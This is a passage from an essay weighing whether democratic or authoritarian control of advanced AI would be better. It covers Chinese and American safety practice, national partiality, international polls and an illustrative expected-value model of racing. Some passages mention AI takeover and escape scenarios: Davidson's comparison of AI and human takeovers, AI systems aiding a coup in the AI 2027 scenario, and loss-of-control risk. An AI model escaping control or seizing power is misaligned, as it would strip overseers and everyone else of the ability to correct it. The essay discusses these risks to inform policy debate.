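Chinese practice has continued to change. Headlines from September and October 2026 in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report a staged release of GLM-5.3 and new limits on using Kimi for cyberattacks. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model and gave up any right to revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives a count of 57 papers on frontier AI safety by Chinese researchers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

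China's rules now mention loss of control too. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from a national standards committee, warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that its development might outpace people's ability to predict and control it. But the framework makes promoting innovation the top priority. It isn't compulsory, though regulators can use it as a benchmark, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in an interview for the Chinese programme *News 1+1* (2026).

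The Future of Life Institute found that China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents hold its companies to a higher standard, on some measures, than Western companies face. But Zhang (2024), a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's lenient approach gave the public little protection and could lead to accidents or even disasters.

The American record is not very reassuring either. In 2026 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, found gaps in how leading American companies monitor their own AI and in their evidence that it is safe.

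Most of these comparisons also measure protection against human criminals, so they show little about whether a company could keep control of a superintelligence. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving among leading models while safety against loss of control was stagnating. A country's models could be far better at refusing malicious requests without the country being any better prepared for an AI that tried to escape.

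### Is the type of government responsible?

Chinese companies might be less careful because they are behind. They have fewer chips for testing, and they can attract users by giving their models away. Companies in democracies have behaved similarly when trying to catch up. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing a safety report. If Chinese companies took the lead, some of these pressures would ease. Anthropic notes that they already seem to be keeping more of their best models private.

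A close race could make both the United States and China less careful. Anthropic argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies will release models too early and governments will hesitate to regulate. It therefore recommends a large American lead, which it thinks would also make China more willing to cooperate on safety. This is plausible, but a lead over China wouldn't stop American companies from racing one another. They did not pause in 2023, when Chinese models were well behind. In 2026, Anthropic itself dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. And if safety rules would barely affect the race, as Astral Codex Ten argues, competition with China is a weak reason not to have them.

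Both countries leave most AI development to competing companies, so neither government has tested how safely it would run a single national project. Such a project might remove the commercial pressure to hurry, but it would also be more secret, even in a democracy.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems, although they take different forms. A Chinese company could test its models with an American method, but it would be much harder to import the independent newspapers and courts that might help an engineer whose warning the company had ignored.

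Democracies have an advantage in letting people report problems, which is probably where the type of government has its clearest effect. China's power to halt a project quickly might compensate, but its leaders have not yet shown that they would use it against a promising AI model for reasons other than politics. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk discussion, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, one speaker thought that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the government was still undecided about it.

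## Is the comparison impartial or national?

People who say democratic control of advanced AI would be better do not always say for whom. They may mean it would be better for everyone, counting a farmer in Kenya or a shopkeeper in Chengdu as much as a voter in Ohio. They may mean only that it would be better for the citizens of the democracy that controls it. Or they may think those citizens are entitled to put themselves first.

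The comparative premise is about everyone, so the other two claims could be true even if it were false. For example, an American might do much better under American control while most of humanity did about equally well under either government.

### From "everyone" to "us"

People often start by defending elections, courts and free speech, which anyone can value. They then argue that American leadership protects these things, and end up treating any loss of American leadership as a loss for humanity. Andreessen, for example, wants to win so that "our way of life" survives, and Senator Ted Cruz has said that AI will reflect the values of whichever nation wins. In these remarks, neither man explains what someone in Brazil would gain.

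"Losing" the AI race to China could mean several things. China might conquer or control other countries, which would be bad for nearly everyone outside China. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system, which would reduce American prestige but would partly be those countries' own choice. Its government might become too strong for anyone to overthrow, which would matter a great deal to people in China and perhaps very little to people in Brazil. Someone who moves between these meanings can use the fear of conquest to justify policies that only protect American influence.

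### May a country favour its own people?

National partiality means giving the interests or values of one's own country more weight than an impartial observer would. Most people do this, and some philosophers defend it.

Thomas Hurka defends partiality towards fellow citizens by appealing to shared history. A couple who have raised children and nursed each other through illness have reasons to care more for each other than for an equally deserving stranger. Hurka argues that fellow citizens can have a weaker bond of the same kind if they have suffered together or done good things together, such as building a national health service. On his account, a shared history of doing evil would not justify the same partiality.

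David Miller argues that members of a nation owe one another special duties, and that the trust between them helps sustain democracy and the welfare state. But he also thinks everyone has basic human rights, which a nation may not violate to benefit its own members.

Cosmopolitans such as Martha Nussbaum reply that nationality is a morally irrelevant accident of birth, and Peter Singer argues that a person's distance from us doesn't make their suffering matter less. Robert Goodin sees special duties to fellow citizens mainly as a way of dividing up duties that everyone owes to everyone, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. He also points out that a government may tax its citizens, conscript them, or divert a river in a way that harms them, but may not do the same to people in neighboring countries.

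Goodin's observation matters here because advanced AI might kill people everywhere. Partiality is most plausible as a permission to help one's own people first. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's medical treatment instead of a stranger's, but he may not drive through a crowd to get her to hospital faster. Hurka and Miller's arguments give no obvious reason to let a country expose billions of foreigners to a catastrophe so that its own citizens can be richer or more powerful.

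A government might answer that it is taking the risk for everyone's good. It then has to count everyone equally, because only a benefit to the world could justify a risk to the world. The United States made this kind of appeal in 1946, when an officer asked the people of Bikini, a Pacific atoll, to leave so that the military could test atomic bombs there "for the good of mankind". A far more powerful test in 1954 exceeded its expected yield and spread fallout over nearby inhabited islands, whose people, like the Bikinians, could not vote in American elections.

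The table uses made-up numbers to show how partiality can change the answer. Racing raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 20 per cent, but it also raises the chance of a democratic winner from 30 to 60 per cent and cuts the chance of an authoritarian one from 60 to 20 per cent.

| | Citizen of the racing democracy | Person in a third country |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a democratic winner | 100 | 60 |
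| Value of an authoritarian winner | 30 | 50 |
| Value of a disaster | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value without racing | 48 | 48 |
| Expected value with racing | 66 | 46 |

Both people prefer a democratic winner, but racing is a good bet only for the citizen. If the citizen's government used the 66 to claim it was racing for humanity, it would be presenting its own people's preferences as everyone's.

This does not prove that racing is wrong. A third country might also suffer if the democracy held back and an aggressive autocracy won, and a state may sometimes impose risks on bystanders in self-defence. If the gap between how bad an autocratic victory and a democratic one would be were larger, the person in the third country would also want the democracy to race. But the gap has to be large for outsiders, and an American's fear of Chinese rule is poor evidence that it is.

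### Four tests for hidden partiality

Few people announce that they are favouring their own country, and many do not notice it. Four questions can help to reveal it.

One way to test whether the comparison is impartial is to swap the names of the United States and China, keep the facts the same and see whether the argument still persuades. Suppose China had competitive elections and independent courts, kept hundreds of military bases abroad and had fought several distant wars since 1990. Suppose the United States had one ruling party, censored the press, had detained about a million members of a minority, had fought no war since 1979 and claimed a self-governing island of 23 million people. An American who judged the governments impartially should then want China to control advanced AI.

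I would be surprised if many did.

The case for American courts, elections and press still holds if the two countries' names are swapped, especially for people who live in the United States. The case for American conduct abroad looks weaker, because many Americans would be alarmed if China had the overseas bases and fought the distant wars that Americans call leadership. But the test is easy to misuse. Americans would also be alarmed if a Chinese company said that China needed a two-year lead to write the world's rules for AI, but that alarm doesn't by itself show bias, because the two governments differ.

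Someone who cares about democracy should be about as happy for Canada, Germany or Japan to lead in AI as for the United States, and perhaps happier, since V-Dem no longer rates the United States as a liberal democracy. A defender of American leadership can fairly answer that none of these countries is close to leading, but should then welcome sharing control with them, as in Forethought's proposal for a joint project. Someone who objects to sharing because it would weaken America is defending American power rather than democracy.

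Democracies also have conflicting interests. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, a fellow NATO member. *Global democracy perception of US collapses, behind Russia and China* (Aris, 2026) describes a 2026 survey in which people in 85 of 98 countries sided more with Greenland and Denmark, and people in only two sided more with the United States. Americans also leaned towards Denmark's side.

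People in Kenya, Brazil and Vietnam would have some reason to want the winner of a race for advanced AI to tolerate criticism, but they would also care how it treated their country. Their histories with the United States and China don't by themselves justify preferring China, but they could affect the choice. A Brazilian might remember that the United States supported the military coup of 1964, and that in 2025 Trump put a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly to protest against the prosecution of a former president. A Kenyan might compare American health aid, and the sudden cuts to it in 2025, with Chinese railways and the debts that paid for them. The American war killed far more Vietnamese people than China's 1979 invasion, but China still disputes Vietnam's waters. Vietnam is also a one-party state, so a party official and an imprisoned blogger in Hanoi might want different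 winners.

One test of the claim that democratic control is better is whether its defenders would still accept it after a change of government. Someone who would trust the United States with superintelligence under Joe Biden but not under Donald Trump, or the reverse, is relying on the president rather than on democracy. Defenders can reply that voters can replace a bad leader, but that helps only if the decisive moment doesn't fall within that leader's term. The test applies to China too, since someone who fears Chinese control under Xi Jinping might trust it more under a reformer like Gorbachev.

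### What people elsewhere think

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the most relevant survey. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 Americans how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The table gives the percentages who answered "a lot" or "some".

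| | United States | China | European Union | Own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 25 countries | 37 | 27 | 53 | 55 |
| Kenya | 62 | 61 | 58 | 54 |
| Brazil | 35 | 32 | 26 | 36 |
| India | 64 | 27 | 44 | 89 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 64 | 58 | 74 |
| Germany | 33 | 23 | 71 | 70 |
| Mexico | 24 | 38 | 35 | 50 |

More people trusted the United States than China in 17 of the 24 other countries, although the difference in Kenya was one point. This gives the premise some support. But in the typical country, many more people trusted the European Union than either of them, and fewer than half trusted the United States.

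Opinion of the United States has fallen since then. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent, while the median for China rose from 32 to 46 per cent. In Kenya, 63 per cent view the United States favourably and 76 per cent view China favourably. In Brazil, the shares are almost equal, at 47 per cent for the United States and 46 per cent for China.

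The same survey suggests that many people judge how a government treats its own citizens separately from how it treats everyone else. Across the 36 countries, a median of 39 per cent said that the American government respects its people's personal freedoms, compared with 26 per cent for China's. But in 17 middle-income countries, a median of 75 per cent said that the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount in other countries' affairs, compared with 45 per cent for China.

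The latest Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey by the research firm Nira Data for a Danish foundation, gives a similar result. Calero (2026), in *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds*, reports that 46,600 people in 85 countries rated other countries in March and April 2026. The net scores, the percentage of positive views minus the percentage of negative ones, were −16 for the United States, −11 for Russia and +7 for China. The American score was +22 two years earlier. China's score also fell, from +14 in Nira Data's *Democracy Perception Index 2025* (2025). Respondents to that edition answered the question "What is your overall perception of...?" by choosing one of five answers from very positive to very negative. The survey reached them through apps and websites, so it missed people who were offline.

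Viewing China favourably does not mean wanting to live under Chinese AI. In another poll, the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil and Vietnam (GZERO Media, 2026), about AI models. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, clear majorities in 11 countries thought China was ahead, but people trusted models from their own country most, followed by Japanese and then American ones. Chinese models attracted both strong trust and strong distrust.

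### What opinion can and cannot show

Surveys can show whether outsiders accept a claim that someone makes on their behalf. If a government says it is racing to build AI for humanity's benefit and much of humanity doesn't trust it, the government at least owes people an explanation. Surveys are much worse at showing what would happen to those outsiders. Half of Kenyans in Pew's 2025 survey had heard nothing about AI, and few people anywhere have thought carefully about superintelligence.

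People's trust in a country to regulate AI also depends heavily on how they feel about that country. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who did not. Those feelings can change quickly. In 2023, 57 per cent of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States and 14 per cent had one of China. By 2026, the figures were 33 per cent for the United States and 44 per cent for China, although neither country had changed its constitution. Polls like these mostly measure reactions to recent leaders and policies.

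Where people want to live is weak evidence for a different ranking. The United States has long been the most popular destination in Gallup's surveys of people who would like to emigrate. But migrants often move for money, as many Filipinos do when they go to work in Saudi Arabia, so they may not pick the country whose government they would most trust with AI.

In autocracies, people may also be afraid to answer honestly. Chinese respondents gave their own country a fairly high score for democracy in the 2026 index. The commentator Arnaud Bertrand, quoted by Aris, argues that fear cannot explain this, because people in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave their countries negative scores. This is reasonable evidence that fear isn't the whole explanation, but people may be more afraid in some autocracies than in others.

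An experiment gives better evidence. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents expressed support for the CCP when asked directly. The researchers also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Only some lists included a statement about the party, so the researchers could estimate support from the difference in average counts without knowing any one person's answer. Measured this way, support was between 50 and 70 per cent.

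Sincere answers can mislead too. Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* repeats the index's warning that favourable answers in countries with restricted media may reflect what the state has told people. This problem is smaller for Pew's questions about trust in AI regulation, because Pew asked them mostly in countries with competitive elections, and not in China.

### Is an authoritarian country necessarily a threat?

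Critics of race rhetoric object that "authoritarian" describes how a government rules at home, while outsiders need to know whether it is aggressive. China has one official military base overseas, in Djibouti, and one mutual defence treaty, with North Korea. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first and has settled many of its land borders by compromise. The critics also think China's leaders have little interest in converting other countries to their system, whereas Americans have often felt a mission to spread theirs.

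This is a useful correction, but it proves less than it seems to. A country can conquer much by attacking only its neighbours, and communist China has fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. It also threatens to take Taiwan by force, though it regards this as an internal matter. It may have held back further away because it lacked the power to act there. In 1895 a European could have dismissed the United States as a distant country with a tiny army, but three years later it took the Philippines from Spain. Advanced AI would give China abilities it has never had, so its past behaviour may be a poor guide to how it would use them.

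Other critics worry about the effects of the rhetoric itself. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI at Cambridge, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, even if nobody was racing at first. Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a determined Chinese race to superintelligence, and that American claims about one could help start it. International relations scholars call a related problem the security dilemma, in which each side arms to protect itself and the other sees this as preparation for an attack.

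A person could therefore think that Chinese control would be much worse and still avoid saying so in ways that make China hurry. But democracies can't prepare for the danger if nobody will discuss it.

### How American control looks from China

Chinese officials describe American dominance in AI as a threat to other countries' development. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and opposes ideological blocs and technological monopolies that would hold some countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

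Scholars in China put less weight on democracy than American writers do. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University has described the US-China rivalry as mainly a contest over digital technology, with ideology playing a smaller part. On this view, Washington restricts chip exports to stay ahead and would do much the same to a democratic China. There is some support for this in the 1980s, when the United States pressed Japan, a democratic ally, to limit its semiconductor exports, although it never tried to keep advanced chips from Japan as it now does from China.

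Some American visions of the future would alarm any Chinese official. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, has an ending in which American and Chinese AI systems help bring about a coup in China, followed by elections. Many Chinese people might be glad of the result, but a government that expects its rival to use AI to remove it has a strong reason to race to develop advanced AI.

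The Chinese position does not pass the tests easily either. Beijing objects to technological monopolies but has restricted exports of rare earths that other countries need. Its emphasis on sovereignty protects governments from foreign interference but does not protect citizens from their own government. A Vietnamese fisherman who has encountered Chinese coastguard ships may doubt that China would use a decisive lead in AI more gently than the United States.

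### Claims that pay

The claim that authoritarian control would be worse is useful to American AI companies. It can help them win military contracts, resist regulation and persuade the government to restrict Chinese competitors, which Anthropic and others have urged it to do. Politicians and defence contractors benefit from the claim too. Other companies profit from the opposite view, such as Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China and has campaigned against export controls.

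None of this makes the premise false. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people believe that fires are dangerous, but fires are still dangerous. A company's interest in a claim affects only how much weight to give its word. If a firm would be 95 per cent likely to make a claim if it were true and 90 per cent likely to make it if it were false, hearing the claim from the firm should move an undecided person from 50 per cent confidence to only about 51. The evidence that the firm cites may still be good, and other people can check it. For example, they don't need to rely on Anthropic's word to confirm that China has detained Uyghurs.

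A claim deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to act on it. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, reportedly forgoing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That suggests some sincerity, although the policy also fits the company's campaign for tighter export controls. An American executive who sincerely believes that American control would be best for the world can still be partial, because he or she has probably spent much more time imagining life under Chinese rule than life under American rule in Nairobi or Hanoi.

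## How much long-run value is at stake?

How much worse authoritarian control would be depends on how likely each kind of control is to leave power in a few hands, how bad that would be, and whether people survive the technology. A simple model can combine these factors. Its numbers are illustrative guesses, but readers can use them to see which disagreements change the answer most.

### A simple model

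The model values whole futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future people could realistically achieve is 1. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) uses this scale and defines its numbers through gambles. A future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best achievable future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction have values below 0. A future is worth −0.5 if a gamble with a two in three chance of that future and a one in three chance of the best achievable future is exactly as good as extinction.

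The model uses five quantities:

- *m* is the chance of a catastrophe that leaves the future worth 0.
- *cA* is the chance, if there is no catastrophe, that power ends in a few hands after an authoritarian win.
- *cD* is the same chance after a democratic win.
- *vC* is the value of a future with closed power, where a few people decide everything.
- *vO* is the value of a future with open power, where many people share it.

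An authoritarian win is then worth (1 − *m*) × [*cA* × *vC* + (1 − *cA*) × *vO*]. A democratic win is worth the same with *cD* in place of *cA*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

regime difference = (1 − *m*) × (*cA* − *cD*) × (*vO* − *vC*)

The formula assumes that catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins, that a few rulers would produce the same kind of future wherever they came from, and that the winner determines the whole future.

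### Three cases

In all three cases, *m* is 0.2, *cA* is 0.9 and *vO* is 0.5.

| | Baseline | Fragile democracy | Cruel rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cD* | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| *vC* | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Value of a democratic win | 0.304 | 0.208 | 0.08 |
| Value of an authoritarian win | 0.184 | 0.184 | −0.32 |
| Regime difference | 0.12 | 0.024 | 0.40 |

In the baseline, a democracy that wins has a 40 per cent chance of losing control to a few people, whose rule would be mediocre but better than extinction. The difference of 0.12 between the regimes is about an eighth of the distance between extinction and the best achievable future.

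The fragile democracy is twice as likely to end with a few people holding power. That makes the regime difference five times smaller, even though the authoritarian state is the same. Two people who agree completely about China could still differ fivefold in their estimates of the regime difference because they disagree about the United States.

If the rulers are cruel, the difference more than triples. An authoritarian win is then worse than extinction, and a democratic win is only slightly better than extinction, because it has a 40 per cent chance of failure and failure is now much worse.

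The result also depends on closed power lasting. Caplan and Clare both put the overall chance of very long-lasting totalitarian rule at 5 per cent or less. If closed power has a 10 per cent chance of becoming permanent, and the future otherwise turns out as well as an open one, *vC* rises from 0.2 to 0.47 and the baseline difference falls to 0.012, a tenth of what it was.

A difference in safety between the democratic and authoritarian winners matters most when the democracy is fragile. In the baseline, the democratic winner's advantage would disappear if it were 32 percentage points more likely than the authoritarian winner to cause a catastrophe. For the fragile democracy, 9 points would be enough.

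### How much extra danger would racing justify?

Suppose racing raises the democratic side's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. In the baseline, that 20-point increase is worth 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 if racing adds no danger.

Each extra percentage point of catastrophe risk lowers expected value by a hundredth of what a future without catastrophe is worth. In such a future, a democratic win is worth 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38, and an authoritarian win is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. With racing, the average is 0.7 × 0.38 + 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.335, so each point of risk reduces expected value by 0.00335. The gain from racing, 0.024, is about 7 times that. Racing therefore breaks even if it raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to about 27 per cent, and does harm if it raises the risk further.

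For the fragile democracy, the gain from racing is only 0.2 × 0.024 = 0.0048. A surviving future is worth 0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.251 on average, so each percentage point of added risk lowers expected value by 0.00251. The gain therefore justifies about 2 percentage points of added risk.

In the case of the cruel rulers, a surviving future is worth 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.05 on average even with racing, so extinction would be an improvement and no added risk would be too much. Anyone who finds this disturbing conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt that closed power would be as bad as −0.5 on average. With *vC* at −0.1, racing would justify about 28 points of added risk. With *vC* at exactly 0, it would justify about 18, the most it could justify at these odds unless closed power is worse than extinction.

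Racing could also make the democracy more fragile, for instance if a hurried government put off audits and concentrated the work in one secret project. If racing raised *cD* from 40 to 54 per cent in the baseline, that would cancel its whole benefit, even if racing added no risk of catastrophe.

Protecting democracy at home can achieve as much as racing. In the baseline, cutting *cD* from 40 to 20 per cent without racing adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.024, the same as racing adds before its dangers are counted. Forethought lists preventing democracies from turning autocratic alongside keeping autocracies from dominating the world after AGI. A government could do both, but if it had to choose, the model gives no general reason to favour racing.

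### How much value might people lose anyway?

The model resembles a simpler one from MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, which multiplies the chance of surviving this century by the expected value of the future if people survive. *Better Futures* illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best achievable one, figures that MacAskill calls close to his own views. Eliminating every risk to survival would then add 2 per cent of the best future's value, while achieving the best future if people survive would add 72 per cent, 36 times as much.

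MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend the low figure of 10 per cent by arguing that one serious mistake could waste most of a future's value even if everyone in it were content. People might treat digital minds as property. They might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who have no friendships or knowledge, when those were what mattered, or make the opposite mistake.

They therefore suggest that a future's value may be more like a product than a sum. Suppose it is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others would score only 0.034.

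*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying positive factors can never give a value below 0, although people could easily create futures worse than nothing. It also points out that the result is very sensitive to the number of factors, since with hundreds of them the average future might be worth 10^-20 of a near-best one.

If MacAskill is right, the model's value of 0.5 for an open future is much too optimistic. But dividing both *vO* and *vC* by five would not change how much risk racing justifies. The regime difference would fall from 0.12 to 0.024, and the value of a surviving future would fall by the same proportion, so the break-even would stay at 7 points. How much risk racing justifies depends on the value of closed futures relative to open ones. The product model gives some support to the comparative premise, because small faults multiply. A closed future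 that was only 20 per cent worse on each of five factors would be worth about a third as much as an open one.

*Better Futures* argues against refusing to compare an American-dominated future with a Chinese-dominated one, though it does not estimate how much better the American-dominated future would be. Most people who worry about AI taking over assume that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that comparison but rule out one between American and Chinese dominance.

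The same essays question whether catastrophe should count as 0. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation eventually. He also gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If a catastrophe were worth 0.1 on average for such reasons, the baseline break-even would rise from 7 to about 10 points.

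### Which takeover would be worst?

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and can watch them constantly, while evolution often favoured selfishness in people. The sadism and vengefulness that he fears in a human usurper also seem less likely in an AI. A human ruler would probably make more disastrous mistakes, unless he took an AI's advice.

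Davidson's argument relies partly on evidence from today's chatbots, and he admits this may be too optimistic. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward success, with much less attention to kindness. Such systems might use the future for something of almost no value to people.

If Davidson is right, an AI takeover might be no worse than closed human rule. Giving both a value of 0.2 would raise the baseline break-even to about 18 points. This applies only if the AI goes on to create something good rather than leaving the universe empty.

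In an interview with Gus Docker in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson also ranks seizures of power by humans. He thinks rule by ten people would still be very bad but much better than rule by one, and rule by a hundred would be better again. A larger group contains more moral views, has to compromise, and is less likely to consist of psychopaths. He also cares about how competent the rulers are and whether they would let other people develop their own ideas. He expects company leaders to be more competent than heads of state, though some are too dogmatic to listen to good advice.

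Davidson's criteria undermine the model's assumption that closed power is equally bad whoever wins, though he gives no values for these outcomes and does not rank countries. If a lone American usurper would produce a future worth 0.1 and a Chinese party committee one worth 0.2, the authoritarian win would be better by 0.04 in the case of the fragile democracy. If China had one unchecked ruler and the American plotters were a group, the adjustment would favor the democracy instead.

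In the same interview, Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years at about 10 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent without AI. The baseline's *cD* is much higher, at 40 per cent, but it also counts the gradual loss of democracy and applies only after a democracy has won control of advanced AI. Davidson's figure includes the chance that such AI takes decades to arrive. If *cD* were 10 per cent, the baseline regime difference would be 0.19.

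### Comparing an American with a Chinese win

The most explicit estimate comes from a simulation posted on an online forum. It sets extinction at 0 and the average result of a careful international project at 1, so its numbers are higher than they would be if 1 meant the best achievable future. In a race, a successful American project is worth 0.95 on average and a successful Chinese one 0.8. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent if the United States leads and 20 per cent if China does.

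Multiplying each value by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 0.855 for an American lead and 0.64 for a Chinese one. About two-fifths of the difference comes from assuming that American developers would be safer.

The contributor valued a Chinese win so highly partly because daily life in China did not seem that bad for most people, and partly because any government would probably waste most of the potential value of space. The contributor also saw a 35 per cent chance, close to the baseline's *cD*, that the Americans in charge of the AI would ignore the public and take power for themselves.

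Racing was worth 0.754, slightly more than the 0.722 if the United States stood aside and let China build the technology more slowly, which surprised the contributor. But the advantage would disappear if racing added about four percentage points of catastrophe risk beyond what the simulation assumed. The United States could instead try to persuade China to join an international project. This was worth 0.748, just below racing, with a 10 per cent chance of success, and 0.774, above racing, with a 20 per cent chance.

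These results are fragile. The simulation drew the two countries' completion dates independently, as if each were developing a different technology, so the United States won only a little more than half the time. The contributor acknowledged this flaw, and also put the chance of disaster at about 55 per cent, far above the 10 per cent used in the simulation.

Other people have ranked the two outcomes without giving numbers. OscarD prefers an American lead for the sake of both safety and moral progress. China is behind, so any lead it gained would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. The United States could have a lead large enough to let it slow down, though it might not do so.

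Wei Dai, replying to OscarD, was torn but leaned slightly towards a future dominated by the CCP, despite his family's history with the party. He thought both futures would be extremely risky if AI arrived soon. He feared, among other things, that Western subcultures would break away and run space colonies with vast computing power under their own rules. In the model's terms, an open future could contain many small closed ones, which might make *vO* much lower than it looks.

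### How ethical views change the answer

People who agree on all the facts can still choose different values for *vO* and *vC*. The table uses the baseline's probabilities and gives an arbitrary example of each view.

| Ethical view | *vO* | *vC* | Regime difference | Added risk that racing justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 7 points |
| Total welfare | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0036 | 14 points |
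| Priority to avoiding suffering | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 40 points |
| Rights and self-government as ends | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 11 points |
| Only people now alive | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.036 | Just under 1 point |

The added-risk figures can be compared across rows because they are ordinary probabilities, but the regime differences cannot be compared directly because the best future is different under each view.

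On the total welfare view, a future's value is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Nearly every realistic future then scores close to 0 relative to the best one, which would use most of the 20 billion galaxies that people could reach, and use them extremely well. The difference between authoritarian and democratic control therefore looks tiny, but racing may be worth more risk than in the baseline if an open society is much more likely to find the best uses. Authoritarian control could also come out ahead if it led to a much larger population. For example, a dictator who filled a thousand galaxies with moderately happy people would produce more total welfare than a free society that stayed in the solar system.

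**Avoiding suffering.** MacAskill tentatively gives suffering between four and ten times as much weight as happiness, and some people give it far more. With weights like these, closed power is frightening even if cruelty is unlikely. For example, if a ruler has a 90 per cent chance of producing a future worth 0.3 and a 10 per cent chance of producing one worth −4, the expected value is −0.13.

The 40 points in the table are weaker support for racing than they may seem. They come mainly from how little survival is worth on this view, about 0.08 on average, which means that extinction would lose little value. Open futures can go wrong as well. *Better Futures* gives an example in which rival groups spend 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out threats to cause suffering. If suffering counted 100 times as much as happiness, that alone would make the whole future worse than extinction. Someone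 who gave happiness no weight would prefer extinction to either country's victory.

**Rights and self-government.** OscarD says that valuing democracy or human rights for their own sake would make a CCP-led future look considerably worse. The table represents this by lowering *vC* from 0.2 to 0.1. But a world run by accountable Americans would still leave most of humanity without a vote, so *vO* might have to fall too. Rights also limit what a government may do to bring about a better result. MacAskill emphasises that even if we judge one outcome better than another, it may still be wrong to impose the risks needed to reach it.

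For **people now alive**, 0 means dying soon in a catastrophe and 1 means the best life they could still have. This scale excludes the distant future, so most of the argument about lock-in no longer applies. The contributor who wrote the simulation would not give up 10 per cent of a lifetime to avoid living as people in China do now. The table uses 10 per cent as the gap between democratic and authoritarian control, and at that size racing justifies less than one percentage point of extra risk. The gap would be wider under a much crueller regime, and a Uyghur prisoner would put it far higher even under the current one.

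Speed also matters more on this view. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, getting it a year earlier could be worth about as much as reducing the risk of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points. This favours building AI quickly whoever wins, so it supports racing only if racing speeds up development.

### Do such numbers inform or mislead?

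Multiplying values by probabilities is a familiar way to choose. The Philosopher, a philosophy journal, gives the example of amputating a limb instead of hoping that an infection won't spread. A surgeon can judge that risk from thousands of earlier infections, but there are no earlier cases of a country winning control of advanced AI. The value of a future lasting millions of years is even harder to estimate than the chance that a few people end up with power, because it is a moral judgement about something people can barely imagine rather than a claim about events.

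MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much can depend on how we measure value. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live free and very happy lives, with no war and little animal suffering. Its value might be 0.0001 if more good is always proportionally better, or 0.8 if value has an upper limit.

They then compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option gives a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible future. If the terrible future is worth −1, the safe option scores 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6 on the view without an upper limit, compared with 0.77 and 0.6 on the view with one. If the view with an upper limit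 also allows a terrible future to be as bad as −10,000, the ambitious option's score falls to about −999.

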